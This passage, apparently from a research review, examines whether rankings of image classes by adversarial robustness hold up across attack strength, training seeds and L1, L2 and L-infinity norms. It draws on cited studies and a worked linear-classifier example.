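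Rankings also become unreliable when an attack succeeds on almost every image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ranked classification models by two tests of adversarial robustness and found a rank correlation of 0.64. Under AutoAttack, the average robustness score fell from 0.20 to 0.04, and the few adversarially trained models scored far above the rest. The paper compares models, not classes, but a class profile would have the same problem, because at a budget that breaks nearly every image, the order of the classes depends on the few images that remain correctly classified.

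### Random seeds

A network's random seed determines its starting weights and usually the order of its training images. Comparing networks that differ only in their seed would show how much of a class pattern comes from chance in training. A brief search found no study that reports how the ranking of classes changes with the seed.

The closest results are mixed, and they concern whole networks or large groups of classes. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% in certified robustness over ten seeds, with a gap of 83% between best and worst. For comparison, it cites a study by Picard in which the accuracy of ImageNet networks had a standard deviation of only 0.1% over 50 seeds. Certified robustness also depends on how easy a network is to verify, so the adversarial distances may vary less than the certificates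 do.

*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) found much smaller variation under attack in ResNet-18 networks trained on a version of CIFAR-100 with many pictures of some classes and few of others. Over five runs, robust accuracy under PGD had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points overall and 0.11 points for what appear to be the rare classes. Accuracy on these classes was below the overall figure in every run, at about 18% compared with 22%, but the obvious cause is that they had fewer training pictures. An average over many classes can also stay constant while individual classes change rank.

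Overall robustness can vary a lot between seeds without changing the order of classes, because a seed might lengthen or shorten all their distances together. The order depends on how much the seed changes one class relative to another. If a seed changes each class average independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two classes has a standard deviation of 0.014. A gap measured in one network should therefore be at least 0.028 before we expect most other seeds to give the same order. Testing more images in a single network would not reduce this variation.

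Burkard and Lagesse trained the same digit network 100 times. Their data could be used to test how often pairs of digits change order in adversarial distance from one run to another, but they reported the spread of the overall mean instead.

### Different norms

The same brief search found no study that ranks classes by distance in several norms on the same networks. Nanda and colleagues' three estimates all measure L2 distance. Tian and colleagues' white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients, instead limit the largest change to any pixel value. Trucks were more robust than average in all 20 of Tian and colleagues' combinations and tended to be farther from the boundary in Nanda and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. This suggests that trucks' above-average robustness may hold across norms. But the networks, the training and the measure of robustness also differed, so the comparison doesn't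 isolate the effect of the norm.

The order of the classes need not stay the same when the norm changes, because the distance formula for a linear classifier divides the logit gap by a different dual norm for each type of distance. As an invented example, the order could change if the nearest boundary for cats depends strongly on 100 pixel values and the nearest boundary for trucks depends weakly on 2,500.

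| | Cats | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Weight differences | 100 values of size 0.1 | 2,500 values of size 0.02 |
| L1 distance | 2.0 | 15 |
| L2 distance | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| L-infinity distance | 0.020 | 0.006 |

Cats are closer to the boundary in L1 and L2, but trucks are closer in L-infinity, where a change can move all 2,500 pixel values at once. All the distances are exact, so the reversal isn't due to estimation error.

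A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55, so the L-infinity distance is at most the L2 distance and at least 1/55 of it. A class that is farther from the boundary than another in L2 is therefore guaranteed to be farther in L-infinity only if its L2 distance is more than about 55 times as large. The order may well stay the same for smaller gaps in practice, but checking this requires measuring both distances.

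The attack pools of Scionis and colleagues cover L1, L2, L-infinity and the number of altered values, and return a distance for each image. Grouping these distances by class would give a class profile in each norm without further attacks. Scionis and colleagues point out that a network that resists small changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixel values. The same could be true of a class within one network.
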